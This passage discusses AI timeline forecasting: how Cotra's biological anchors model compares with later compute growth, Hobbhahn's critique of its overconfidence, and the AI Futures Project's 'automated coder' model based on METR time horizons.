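It is still some evidence, because Moravec reports that many experienced AI researchers found a few centuries more believable than thirty years. His argument that AI would advance quickly once it had faster computers has held up much better than theirs.

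Cotra's median, by contrast, now looks too late, although much of her model's structure has held up. Crox reran Davidson's version with the measured growth rates and got 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting only two numbers in the original model would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. He also notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so the average is close to the medium-horizon anchor, which he finds the most plausible. He cannot tell whether the method worked as intended or succeeded by luck.

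The corrected date is little evidence of whether the brain was the right benchmark, because when effective compute grows this fast, very different benchmarks give similar dates. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the simple calculation from GPT-3 reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2031. If that anchor were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only three years. Across all six anchors, the dates run from 2024 to 2037, compared with 2032 to 2065 at Cotra's assumed pace. The earlier range assumes that 10.7-fold growth continues, but budgets cannot keep growing fast enough to sustain it for long.

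A wider range for the growth rate would have better prepared readers for the error. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which algorithms and computing prices improve. In the original model, transformative AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving by what Alexander estimates is today's median forecast date.

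A more recent model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps Cotra's idea of growing effective compute but uses METR's time horizons as its benchmark. The group estimates from these how much effective compute an AI would need to become an "automated coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, but the forecasters still have to judge how long a time horizon an automated coder would need.
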